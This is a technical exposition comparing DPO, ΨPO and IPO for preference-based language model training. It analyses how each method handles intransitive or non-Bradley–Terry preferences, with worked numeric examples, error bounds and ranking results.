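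Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with 16 items. They built two preference tables with the same projection, one that satisfies Bradley–Terry and one that violates it, and trained a small neural network on samples from each.

| | Score error, 128 labels | Score error, 131,072 labels | Probability error, 128 labels | Probability error, 131,072 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
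| Bradley–Terry table | 0.242 | 0.098 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Other table | 0.253 | 0.073 | 0.102 | 0.066 |

The score error, which is the distance from the scores of the shared projection, fell by about the same amount for both tables. The error in the predicted preference probabilities was higher for the second table at every sample size, by a factor of about 1.5 with 128 labels and 2.4 with 131,072. Stable scores are therefore poor evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, because training converges to the projection's scores even when the model is wrong.

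The scores can also fit perfectly because of how developers built the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues describe a case where winners and losers come independently from two sources. For example, a strong model might write every winner, producing A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a weak model writes every loser, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. When A is paired with B, the odds that A is labeled the winner are (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.2) = 2.5. The odds of B over C are also 2.5, and those of A over C are 6.25, which is 2.5 × 2.5, so the loop sum is zero.

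When an unrestricted policy is trained with DPO on such data, its probability of giving a response is proportional to the reference probability times (p_strong/p_weak)^(1/β), where p_strong and p_weak are the strong and weak models' probabilities of producing that response. Pukdee and colleagues also prove, conversely, that for any table that satisfies Bradley–Terry, some pair of independent sources would produce the same preference probabilities. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show whether the labels reflect consistent human judgments or simply record which model wrote the response.

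This construction requires the winner and loser to be independent. If developers produce the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may then be a poor model of the data.

### The loss that no score can remove

The loop sum measures how far one triple of responses departs from Bradley–Terry. To measure the departure across a whole distribution of responses μ, Wills and colleagues draw three responses independently from μ, square their loop sum, and average over draws and prompts. They call the result the triangle-curl, here written I. It is zero exactly when the preferences satisfy Bradley–Terry, ignoring comparisons that occur with probability zero.

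Their main theorem compares DPO's lowest attainable loss with the loss of a predictor that can give every pair its own log-odds. The difference is the excess loss. If the scores can take any values, the theorem gives

excess loss ≤ I/24.

The constant comes from two facts. First, the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds raises the loss by at most e²/8. Second, the smallest average squared error that score differences can achieve is I/3, which is reached when each response's score is its mean log-odds against a draw from μ. If the network cannot produce those scores exactly, the bound has a second term, equal to one eighth of the average squared error in the score differences.

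The evenly sampled cycle example satisfies the bound. Three independent draws give three different responses with probability 2/9, and the squared loop sum is then 4.159² = 17.30. When a response repeats, the loop sum is zero, so the triangle-curl is 3.84 and the bound is 0.160. Two independent draws give different responses with probability 2/3, and each such comparison has an excess loss of 0.193. Comparisons of a response with itself have none, because 0.5 is the correct prediction for them. The average excess loss is therefore 0.128, or 80% of the bound.

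The bound is much looser in the ranked example. Under even sampling, the triangle-curl is 1.75, which gives a bound of 0.073, while the actual excess loss is 0.013. The ranked example has a large loop sum mainly because 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. At such extreme values, a sizable error in the log-odds barely changes the predicted probability, but it enters the triangle-curl in full. A few nearly unanimous comparisons can therefore produce a high triangle-curl while adding little to DPO's excess loss.

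The proof uses the average log-odds only to show that some set of scores has a loss below the bound. DPO learns different scores. In the ranked example, the average log-odds are 0.87 for X and 1.40 for Y, which would rank Y first, but DPO ranks X first because X has the higher average win rate.

For a lower bound, Wills and colleagues assume that all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, for some δ between 0 and 0.5. The excess loss is then at least δ²I/6. The assumption keeps predictions away from 0 and 1, where the loss is almost linear in the log-odds and an error in the log-odds can add very little loss. In the cycle example, δ can be anything below 0.2, which gives a lower bound of up to 0.026. The proof also works with δ(1 − δ) in place of δ², which raises this to 0.102, much closer to the actual excess loss of 0.128.

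*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives a similar lower bound that weights each triple separately, so one nearly unanimous comparison does not weaken the bound for all the others. For the cycle example, the bound is 0.034. It applies only to scores whose predictions are no more extreme than the true probabilities. The paper calls this condition mild, but the best scores for the ranked example violate it, since they predict 0.95 for X over Z where the true probability is 0.90.

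A larger network does not remove the excess loss caused by the cycle. Wills and colleagues consider networks that compute the score with ReLU units, a standard building block, and assume that the average log-odds vary smoothly with the text's numerical representation. As the network grows, its error in approximating those scores shrinks towards zero, but the I/24 term stays. To prove that some excess loss always remains, they limit the scores to a fixed range and assume that the true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The cycle example does not need the limit on scores, because 0.128 is the minimum over scores of any size. More data reduces the error from estimating the scores, a third term in their analysis, but does not reduce the triangle-curl.

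Dong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a richer representation of responses can make the fit worse. They consider reward models that convert each response into a list of features and compute a score from that list, and they extend the argument to DPO. They divide the excess loss into a part due to information lost when different responses have the same features and a part due to disagreement that no score can reconcile. In their example, each response beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3, as in the table for the three friends choosing a restaurant. If two of the three responses have the same features, they must receive the same score. Giving all three different features allows their scores to differ, but no set of scores can fit the cycle.

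In this example, the richer features don't change the lowest achievable loss. Equal scores are optimal with either set of features, and the excess loss is 0.038 under even sampling with independent draws, but it moves from the first category to the second. More generally, if the richer features contain all the information in the poorer ones and the score can be any function of them, the lowest possible loss cannot rise, because the score need not use the extra information. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest excess loss at an intermediate number of features. Cycles alone could not explain such a result, but limited data or restrictions on the score function could.

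The excess loss doesn't directly measure how often DPO predicts the right winner. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the average probability that people agree with the model's choice, with half credit for ties. Equal scores in the cycle example make every comparison a tie, so the accuracy is 50%. Ranking A first, B second and C last would get two of the three comparisons right, for an average of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 60%. A predictor that scores pairs directly could reach 80%. Minimizing the logistic loss is guaranteed to give the highest accuracy when each pair can have its own log-odds, but with one score per response it can produce ties instead of a more accurate ranking.

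### When the policy class is the limit

A network can also fail to fit preferences that satisfy Bradley–Terry perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this case. Every response is assumed to have a true reward and labels follow Bradley–Terry, so all loop sums are zero. However, the network has too few parameters to produce every policy, and no policy it can produce has an implicit reward that matches the true one. DPO then finds the nearest table, as in the KL projection described above, but only among those the network can produce.

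The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy produces each a third of the time. The trained policy has a single parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The implicit rewards, up to a constant, are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the implicit reward of the first response lowers that of the second by the same amount.

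If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair and sets βθ close to 1. The second response, which has the highest true reward, then gets the lowest score. With β = 1, the policy's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If all three pairs are equally common, the second response correctly ranks first. The order again depends on sampling, even though the preferences satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly. The theorem that rules out this dependence applies only to policies that can take any form, so an order that changes with the sampling does not prove that the preferences are intransitive, or even that the loop sum is non-zero.

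RLHF with a separate reward model behaves differently here because the reward model can learn the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 even though the policy cannot represent them. Reinforcement learning then chooses the best value of θ for those rewards. With β = 1, this raises the expected reward from 1 to about 1.42. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF in the previous section does not apply because it assumed an unrestricted policy.

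Restricted policies and cyclic preferences therefore need different remedies. In the three-response example, a second policy parameter would be enough to represent the true rewards. For large networks, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the rewards in the DPO loss so that the rewards can take values the policy alone cannot produce. In their experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. The auxiliary variables adjust the reward of each response rather than of each pair, so the loop sums of the predictions remain zero. AuxDPO therefore could not fit the cycle example any better than an unrestricted policy trained with DPO.

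## Ψ-preference optimization: what changing Ψ alters

According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores can stand in for pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to one set of responses stays accurate on the new responses the policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first. Azar and colleagues proposed Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO), whose objective is stated in preferences rather than scores, to try to avoid both.

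### The objective

ΨPO chooses the policy that maximizes

E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the policy produces y and the opponent y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ. The function Ψ converts a probability of winning into a payoff. It can be any function that never decreases, so a higher probability of winning never earns less. If Ψ is the identity, meaning Ψ(P) = P, the first term is the probability that the policy's response beats a draw from μ. If Ψ(P) = log[P/(1 − P)], the first term is the average log-odds. The KL term is the same as in RLHF.

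The objective contains no reward and assumes nothing about the preference table, so one can insert the entries of the cycle example directly.

### One number per response

For a single prompt, the first term of the objective is

Σ π(y) [ Σ μ(y′) Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ],

where the outer sum runs over y and the inner one over y′. The policy does not appear in the inner sum. Call that sum g(y), the average payoff of y against opponents from μ. The objective then becomes

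Σ π(y) g(y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

which is the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward. Its solution therefore has the same form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( g(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of the optimal policy is thus g, up to a constant, and differences in g add up to zero around any three responses.

The score is transitive because it averages over opponents. The derivation doesn't use the fact that Ψ never decreases, and it would work for any payoff that depends on two responses, as long as the opponents come from a fixed distribution. Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF could optimize the version where Ψ is the identity by using the average win rate as the reward.

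In the cycle example with even sampling, A, B and C all have the same average payoff, [Ψ(0.5) + Ψ(0.8) + Ψ(0.2)]/3. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy for every Ψ and every β. With μ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the averages differ:

g(C) − g(A) = 0.4 [ Ψ(0.8) − Ψ(0.5) ],
g(A) − g(B) = 0.4 [ Ψ(0.5) − Ψ(0.2) ].

Both differences are positive for any strictly increasing Ψ, so the order is C, A, B, as with DPO. With a small β, the policy again answers C almost every time, although most people prefer B to C. This is the correct solution of the objective, which rewards only wins against μ.

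ΨPO's score means something different from DPO's. DPO's score differences predict log-odds, and in this example they wrongly predict that people prefer C to B. When Ψ is the identity, g(C) − g(B) = 0.24 is the true difference between the two responses' average win rates. It doesn't indicate which response people prefer in a direct comparison, so ΨPO's score can be accurate even for a cyclic table.

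### What the choice of Ψ decides

In a strongly transitive table, a higher-ranked response never has a lower average payoff, whatever Ψ and μ are, for the same reason that it never has a lower average win rate. Ψ then affects only the sizes of the gaps. The order can depend on Ψ in other tables, and in the ranked example it does. These are the average payoffs under even sampling:

| Ψ(P) | X | Y | Z | Ranked first |
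|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if P is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | X |
| P (identity) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.20 | X |
| log[P/(1 − P)] (log-odds) | 0.87 | 1.40 | −2.26 | Y |

These three choices correspond to established methods of ranking items from comparisons, and *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) defines all three. The step function gives the Copeland rule, which counts the opponents an item usually beats. The identity gives the Borda rule. The log-odds give HodgeRank, which finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared error.

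The step function would recover the order of any transitive table without ties, provided μ gives every response positive probability, because a higher-ranked response beats a lower-ranked one and everything the lower-ranked one beats. Using this Ψ requires knowing which side of 0.5 each probability lies on, but most datasets have one label per pair. A single label supplies only Ψ(1) or Ψ(0), and the average of these over many labels is a straight-line function of P, so the step function applied to single labels gives the same result as the identity. Only a straight-line Ψ can be estimated without bias this way, and Azar and colleagues derive a loss for sampled labels only for the identity, a method they call IPO.

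Ψ also determines when the choice of opponents matters. The gap g(y) − g(y′) is the average, over opponents z drawn from μ, of Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) − Ψ(P(y′ ≻ z)), so it is independent of μ only if this difference is the same for every opponent. When Ψ is the log-odds, this holds for every pair of responses exactly when the preference table satisfies Bradley–Terry. When Ψ is the identity, the gap can depend on μ even for Bradley–Terry tables. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and A beats C with probability 0.941, as Bradley–Terry requires. With the log-odds, the gap between A and B is 1.386 for any μ. With the identity, it is 0.30 if every opponent is A or B, but 0.14 if every opponent is C.

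### Is DPO the log-odds case?

Papers often describe DPO as ΨPO with the log-odds as Ψ. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, states that RLHF and DPO share the ΨPO objective for this choice. Azar and colleagues call both methods special cases in their abstract, but their Proposition 1 proves this only for preferences that satisfy Bradley–Terry. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) states this condition.

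The proof is short. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of y against y′ are s(y) − s(y′). Averaging over opponents gives

g(y) = s(y) − Σ μ(y′) s(y′).

The last term is the same for every y, so g and s lead to the same optimal policy. RLHF and DPO also reach that policy when their fitted scores match the true ones.

Outside Bradley–Terry, no true scores exist, and ΨPO with the log-odds and DPO fit different scores instead. ΨPO averages each response's log-odds, which is the least-squares fit that Wills and colleagues use in their bound, while DPO uses the logistic fit. The equivalence of DPO and RLHF in Proposition 4 still holds because both use the logistic fit, but the proposition does not extend to ΨPO.

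With two responses there is only one comparison, so Bradley–Terry always holds and the methods agree. Three responses are enough to separate them, as the ranked example shows under even sampling:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ΨPO with log-odds | 0.87 | 1.40 | −2.26 |
| Score, DPO | 0 | −0.20 | −2.95 |
| Trained policy, ΨPO with log-odds, β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | about 0% |
| Trained policy, DPO, β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | about 0% |

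Both methods start from a reference policy that produces each response a third of the time. After training on the same preferences with the same β, the ΨPO policy almost always produces Y, while the DPO policy mostly produces X.

Least squares divides the loop sum of 2.80 equally among the three comparisons, so each predicted log-odds is off by 0.93. X leads Y by only 0.405, so this error puts Y ahead. The logistic fit puts most of the error on Y over Z, where it predicts log-odds of 2.75 instead of 4.60. This lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.94 and adds little to the loss. For a given small error in the log-odds, the increase in logistic loss is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.24 for a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99.

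ΨPO's optimum has an explicit formula for any table, but Chen, He and colleagues can characterize DPO's optimum only implicitly, through the Bradley–Terry table that DPO fits.

Azar and colleagues warn that maximizing log-odds can have counterintuitive effects even when preferences are transitive. They equate log-odds with the Elo score, a chess rating equivalent to a Bradley–Terry score, and cite *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022). But the Elo score in that paper is the logistic fit over all pairs, weighted equally, which corresponds to DPO under even sampling rather than to averaged log-odds.

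Bertrand and colleagues consider three players. The first beats each of the others with probability p, and the second beats the third with probability q, where both probabilities exceed 0.5. When p is close to 0.5 and q is close to 1, Elo wrongly ranks the second player first. Comparing average win rates shows that this happens when q > 3p − 1, which is impossible once p reaches 2/3. Averaged log-odds give the same wrong ranking when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed the cube of p/(1 − p), which can happen for any p below 1 if q is large enough. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.95, Elo's logistic fit ranks the first player first, but averaged log-odds rank the second player first. The problem affects both DPO and ΨPO with the log-odds, but it is more serious for ΨPO with the log-odds.

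Azar and colleagues also report an experiment with four responses, in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with probability 0.75. At β = 0.1, IPO favored the fourth response and DPO the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first response's 0.99 win rate against the second, but the published preference table doesn't support this if responses are sampled evenly. The fourth response has higher average log-odds than the first (0.82 versus 0.60), so ΨPO with the log-odds would favor it. It also has a higher average win rate (0.69 versus 0.50), so an exact DPO fit would favor it too. For DPO to favor the first response at its optimum, the second would have to make up more than half of the responses drawn for comparison. Uneven sampling or incomplete training could explain the result, so it is weak evidence about how DPO handles cycles.

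### Near-certain preferences and the KL term

Azar and colleagues' main practical argument against the log-odds is that they grow without bound as the probability of winning approaches 1, and eventually outweigh any KL penalty. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.405 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.990 to 0.993.

Take two responses that the reference policy and μ each produce half the time, and set β = 10, a very strong pull towards the reference. The optimal policy produces the preferred response this often:

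| Probability that it is preferred | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 53.5% | 61.3% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Identity | 50.7% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

With two responses, Proposition 1 applies, so the log-odds row also describes DPO as long as the preference probability is below 1. At exactly 1, DPO's loss has no minimum, and training moves the probability of the preferred response towards 100% without reaching it. Increasing β from 10 to 1,000 would not change this limit.

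If Ψ is bounded, a large enough β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy, even when preferences are unanimous. If the highest and lowest values of Ψ differ by w, no two average payoffs can differ by more than w, and no two log-ratios of optimal to reference probability can differ by more than w/β. For the identity, w is 1.

Small groups of annotators often agree unanimously. If 80% of people prefer one response, there is a 51% chance that three independent annotators all choose it. When they do, the observed log-odds are infinite, although the true value is 1.386.

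### Overfitting is not a matter of cycles

Azar and colleagues give two explanations for this overfitting. In the introduction, they attribute it to the Bradley–Terry assumption that scores can replace pairwise preferences, and in the conclusion they present dropping that assumption as the way to avoid it. In the body of the paper, they attribute it to using an unbounded Ψ without a separate reward model. The second explanation fits their experiments better.

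*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* reports an experiment that trained policies on three responses with one label for each pair. Such labels can form either a ranking (a over b, b over c, a over c) or a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), and the experiment used the ranking. DPO converged to always producing the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

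DPO would not have overfitted the cycle. As in the cycle example with even sampling, equal scores minimize the loss, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. More generally, the logistic fit has finite scores exactly when, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A ranking with unanimous labels fails this condition because the top response never loses, which is why DPO overfits the transitive data in this experiment.

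In another experiment, people were indifferent between all of 1,000 responses, so every true preference probability was 0.5 and Bradley–Terry held exactly. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 labels at random. DPO concentrated on the few responses that happened to win, and at low β it pushed the probabilities of some others down to e^−57. Increasing β made IPO's policy nearly uniform, the correct answer here, but had little effect on DPO. In a smaller version with 100 responses, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of labels grew, though IPO needed far fewer. More data fixed DPO's overfitting, but it can't make one score per response represent a cycle.

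The remedies are separate as well. Capping the log-odds at a large value would bound Ψ, but the average over opponents would still be one number per response, so the resulting ranking would still be transitive. A network that reads both responses and outputs their log-odds can represent a cycle, but training it with the logistic loss on a unanimous pair would still push its prediction towards infinity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a different penalty to prevent overoptimization. It likewise proves its main results under Bradley–Terry, then treats preferences that need not be transitive as an extension.

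A bounded Ψ limits the exact optimum, but training on samples may not find that optimum. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the data may not determine how much probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix, where the reference policy produces three responses equally often but μ includes only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, including one that produces the third response 99.9% of the time. Azar and colleagues therefore guarantee a unique optimum only when μ covers the same responses as the reference policy. Jiang and colleagues argue that real preference data almost never constrain the policy this fully, and they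 replace the KL penalty with a term that trains the policy directly on the reference policy's data.

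## IPO: free of the Bradley–Terry assumption, still one score per response

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is ΨPO with the identity as Ψ. Its objective is the policy's average win rate against opponents from μ, minus the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues derived a loss from this objective that uses the same labeled pairs as DPO. The derivation assumes nothing about the preference table. But the loss trains the same log-ratios as DPO, one per response, so an IPO-trained policy cannot represent a cycle either.

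### From win rates to a squared loss

Write w(y) for the average win rate of y, and u(y) for its log-ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y). The optimal policy for the objective is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( w(y)/β ), so for any two responses

u(y) − u(y′) = [ w(y) − w(y′) ] / β.

DPO's derivation contains the same equation, with the log-odds in place of the difference in win rates. Suppose two responses are equally common and 80% of people prefer the first. Their win rates are 0.65 and 0.35. With β = 0.1, the target log-ratio gap is therefore 3 for IPO and 13.86 for DPO.

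To find a policy that satisfies the equation for all pairs at once, draw both responses from μ and penalize the squared error:

E[ ( u(y) − u(y′) − [ w(y) − w(y′) ]/β )² ].

The optimal policy brings this loss to zero. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has no other minimum, local or global, among policies that cover the same responses as μ and the reference policy. The loss is quadratic in the log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of them is the only change that never affects the loss, and normalization cancels that constant.

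Developers don't know the win rates, however. They have labels, so IPO replaces w(y) − w(y′) with I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if y′ won. Each labeled pair can enter the loss in both orders, once with the winner first and I = 1, and once with the loser first and I = 0. If h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the average of the two terms is

½( h − 1/β )² + ½h² = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + 1/(4β²).

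The last term does not depend on the policy. What remains is the IPO loss,

E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ].

The 2024 conference version of the paper multiplies this loss by β, unlike the preprint (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023). The factor doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the gradient with respect to h at the start of training the same size for every β.

In the example pair from the DPO section, the log-ratios were 5 and −3, a gap of 8. With β = 0.1, IPO's target for this gap is 5, so IPO would narrow it, while DPO would keep widening it.

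Every comparison has the same target, but the optimal gaps still depend on how strongly people prefer one response, because labels disagree. If a share P of people choose y over y′, the target for u(y) − u(y′) is 1/(2β) for that share of the labels and −1/(2β) for the rest, so the average target is (P − 0.5)/β. For an 80% preference and β = 0.1, that is 3, as before. With a single label per prompt, an unrestricted policy gives every winner a lead of 1/(2β). Differences in win rates then affect training only to the extent that the network generalizes across similar prompts.

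### Why labels can replace win rates

The replacement needs justification because the label and the quantity it replaces do not agree pair by pair, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. In the evenly sampled cycle example, the label for A against B averages 0.8, but the quantity it replaces is zero because A and B have the same average win rate. Proposition 3 of Azar and colleagues shows that the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on the policy, so the same policy minimizes both.

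To prove it, expand both squares. The term (u(y) − u(y′))² appears in both losses, and the squares of the label and of the win-rate difference do not involve the policy. Only the cross-terms remain, so it is enough to show that

E[ (u(y) − u(y′)) I ] = E[ (u(y) − u(y′)) (w(y) − w(y′)) ].

On the left, take u(y)I first. Fix y and average over y′. Because y′ comes from μ independently of y, the label averages w(y), which gives E[u(y)w(y)]. For u(y′)I, fix y′ instead. The label now records how often y′ loses, so it averages 1 − w(y′). The left side is therefore

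E[ u(y)w(y) ] − E[ u(y)(1 − w(y)) ] = E[ u(y)(2w(y) − 1) ].

Multiplying out the right side gives four products. In two of them, u and w belong to the same response, and these add up to 2E[u(y)w(y)]. In the other two, they belong to different responses, so by independence each product equals E[u(y)] times the average of w over μ. That average is one half, because exactly one response wins each comparison. Subtracting the second pair from the first again gives E[u(y)(2w(y) − 1)].

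The proof uses two facts that matter for cycles. The first is that the gap splits into one term for each response. Each log-ratio is then multiplied by a label averaged over opponents, which removes anything specific to the pair. If a network could learn a separate gap for every pair, the label loss would be lowest when each gap was (P − 0.5)/β. In the cycle example, the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A would each be 0.3/β, adding up to 0.9/β around the loop. The squared loss is therefore compatible with a cycle, but the log-ratios rule one out because their differences must add up to zero around any loop.

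The second fact is that the two draws are independent. This fails in the earlier case where developers never compare X with Z. IPO fits the other two comparisons exactly, with X ahead of Y by 0.1/β and Y ahead of Z by 0.49/β. Like DPO, it puts X first even though Y wins a larger share of its comparisons than X does. Real datasets can violate independence too. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the two responses always come from different models. Omitting comparisons of a response with itself is harmless, because the gap in such a comparison is zero under every policy.

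### Does IPO escape the Bradley–Terry model?

Azar and colleagues write that IPO "by construction bypasses" the Bradley–Terry assumption. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, present it as ordinary RLHF with a different reward, a response's average win rate against responses drawn from the reference policy. They also note that the DPO and IPO losses are both functions of the same log-ratio gap. The first description suggests that IPO can handle preferences that no score can represent, while the second suggests that it still relies on a score, as ordinary RLHF does.

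Both descriptions are correct. Every preference table has average win rates, and some policy has the log-ratio gaps that those win rates require. The win-rate form of the loss therefore reaches zero for every table, including the cycle example. DPO's policy is guaranteed to maximize the true reward minus the KL penalty, which is meaningless if people's preferences do not follow from a true reward, whereas IPO's policy is guaranteed to maximize the average win rate against μ minus the KL penalty, which is meaningful for any table.

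But the target is attainable only because averaging over opponents has already removed the cycle. In the label form of the loss, the cycle remains in the constant that Proposition 3 sets aside. With β = 1, the evenly sampled cycle example has a minimum IPO loss of 0.25 on comparisons between different responses. A predictor with a separate gap for each pair would reach 0.16. The corresponding figures for DPO were 0.693 and 0.500. Neither method can fit the cycle with score differences. IPO finds those closest to P − 0.5 in squared error, while DPO finds those that best predict P under the logistic loss.

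In the cycle example with even sampling, IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, as DPO does. Hu and colleagues argue that, for almost any preference data, both losses fall as the policy moves away from the reference, even if the reference was already ideal. The evenly sampled cycle is an exception because every response has the same average win rate. If the reference policy and μ are both (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), IPO and DPO give the following policies.

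| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| IPO policy, β = 0.1 | 45.3% | 4.5% | 50.1% |
| DPO policy, β = 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.004% | 98.0% |

IPO's policy is less extreme because its scores in this example are proportional to DPO's and about a quarter of their size. IPO represents the cycle no better than DPO does, since with β = 0.024 it would give almost exactly the policy that DPO gives with β = 0.1.

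### The same order as DPO, with smaller gaps

When both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from μ, DPO and IPO rank responses by log-ratio in the same order, because the DPO optimum matches average win rates. The policies' probabilities also follow this order if the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

At the same β, DPO's log-ratio gaps are always at least four times IPO's. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the average win rate that DPO predicts for a response rises by at most a quarter of any increase in its score. A win-rate difference of d therefore requires a DPO score difference of at least 4d. Developers who compare the two methods at a single β are also comparing a strong update with a weak one.

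Rescaling β cannot always make the two policies agree. The optima below are for the ranked example under even sampling, with a reference policy that produces each response a third of the time.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.203 |
| DPO score | 0 | −0.20 | −2.95 |
| IPO policy, β = 0.1 | 58.7% | 40.7% | 0.6% |
| DPO policy, β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | about 0% |

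The DPO gap is 5.5 times the IPO gap for X and Y and 6.4 times for Y and Z, so no single β would match both. The ratio is larger for more lopsided comparisons because σ flattens as the score difference increases.

If the pairs are not independent draws, IPO and DPO can even rank the responses differently. Suppose developers compare four responses only in a chain. K beats L with probability 0.7, L beats M with probability 0.7, and N beats M with probability 0.85. Both methods can fit all three comparisons exactly. IPO adds the distances from one half, which puts K ahead of N by 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.05. DPO adds the log-odds, 0.847 + 0.847 − 1.735 = −0.04, which puts N ahead of K.

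### When the response that beats all others is not first

Ranking by average win rate can go wrong without a cycle. Change one entry of the ranked example, so that X beats Z with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. X still beats both of the others and Y still beats Z, so preferences are transitive. Under even sampling the average win rates become 0.60 for X, 0.63 for Y and 0.27 for Z. Both methods now put Y first:

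| β = 0.1, even reference policy | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO policy | 41.9% | 56.6% | 1.5% |
| DPO policy | 19% | 81% | about 0% |

DPO predicts that people choose X over Y 46% of the time, although 60% of them do. IPO makes no such prediction, but it also shifts the policy toward Y relative to X. Y scores higher because its near-certain win over Z outweighs its loss to X. When all pairs are sampled equally often, this happens whenever X's win rate against Z is below 0.79.

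In voting theory, a response that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability, some preference table has a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first. Their construction has three responses, sampled with probabilities μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃. The first beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + μ₃/4, and the second beats the third with probability 1/2 + (2μ₁ + 2μ₂ + μ₃)/4. The second response's average win rate is higher than the first's by μ₃(μ₁ + μ₂)/4, so IPO ranks it above the first. With even sampling, the first response beats each of the others 58.3% of the time and the second beats the third 91.7% of the time. The average win rates are 0.556, 0.611 and 0.333, respectively.

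The Condorcet winner can rank well below first. Suppose the first of four responses beats each of the others with probability 0.51, the second beats the third and fourth with probability 0.99, and the third beats the fourth with probability 0.99. If μ puts nearly all its probability on the fourth response, the second and third have average win rates near 0.99 and the first has one near 0.51, so the first response, which is the Condorcet winner, comes third. Chen and colleagues generalize this example to any number of responses and show that a suitable μ can put the Condorcet winner in any position except last.

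In these results, μ is fixed before the table is chosen. If developers could choose μ to suit the table, they could always put a Condorcet winner first by drawing it almost every time. Its average win rate would then be close to 0.5, and every other response's would be lower, because each loses to it. μ need not be so extreme in the modified ranked example, where X comes first as long as Z makes up less than about 26% of the draws.

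Chen and colleagues extend this to preferences with cycles at the top. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. In the cycle example it is A, B and C, and adding a fourth response that loses to all three would not change it. There is always a μ under which every member of the Smith set ranks above every response outside it. With the fourth response added, one such μ draws A, B and C almost equally often and the fourth very rarely. Chen and colleagues consider such distributions plausible because a well-trained model produces good responses more often than a uniform sampler would. But choosing one deliberately requires knowing the preference table, and they leave estimating it to future work.

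Reproducing an entire ranking is harder still. Chen and colleagues state that for some transitive tables, no μ that gives every response positive probability produces the right order. The following table, which ranks E first, then F, G and H, is one example.

| | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| G | 0.25 | 0.05 | – | 0.60 |
| H | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | – |

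E does better than F by 0.1 when the opponent is E or F, but worse by 0.2 when it is G or H. E therefore ranks above F only if G and H together make up less than a third of the draws. By the same calculation, G ranks above H only if E and F together make up less than a third. The four shares add up to one, so these conditions cannot both hold.

All these orderings also apply to DPO when the draws are independent, so replacing DPO with IPO does not solve the problem. As before, only strong transitivity guarantees the right order for every μ.

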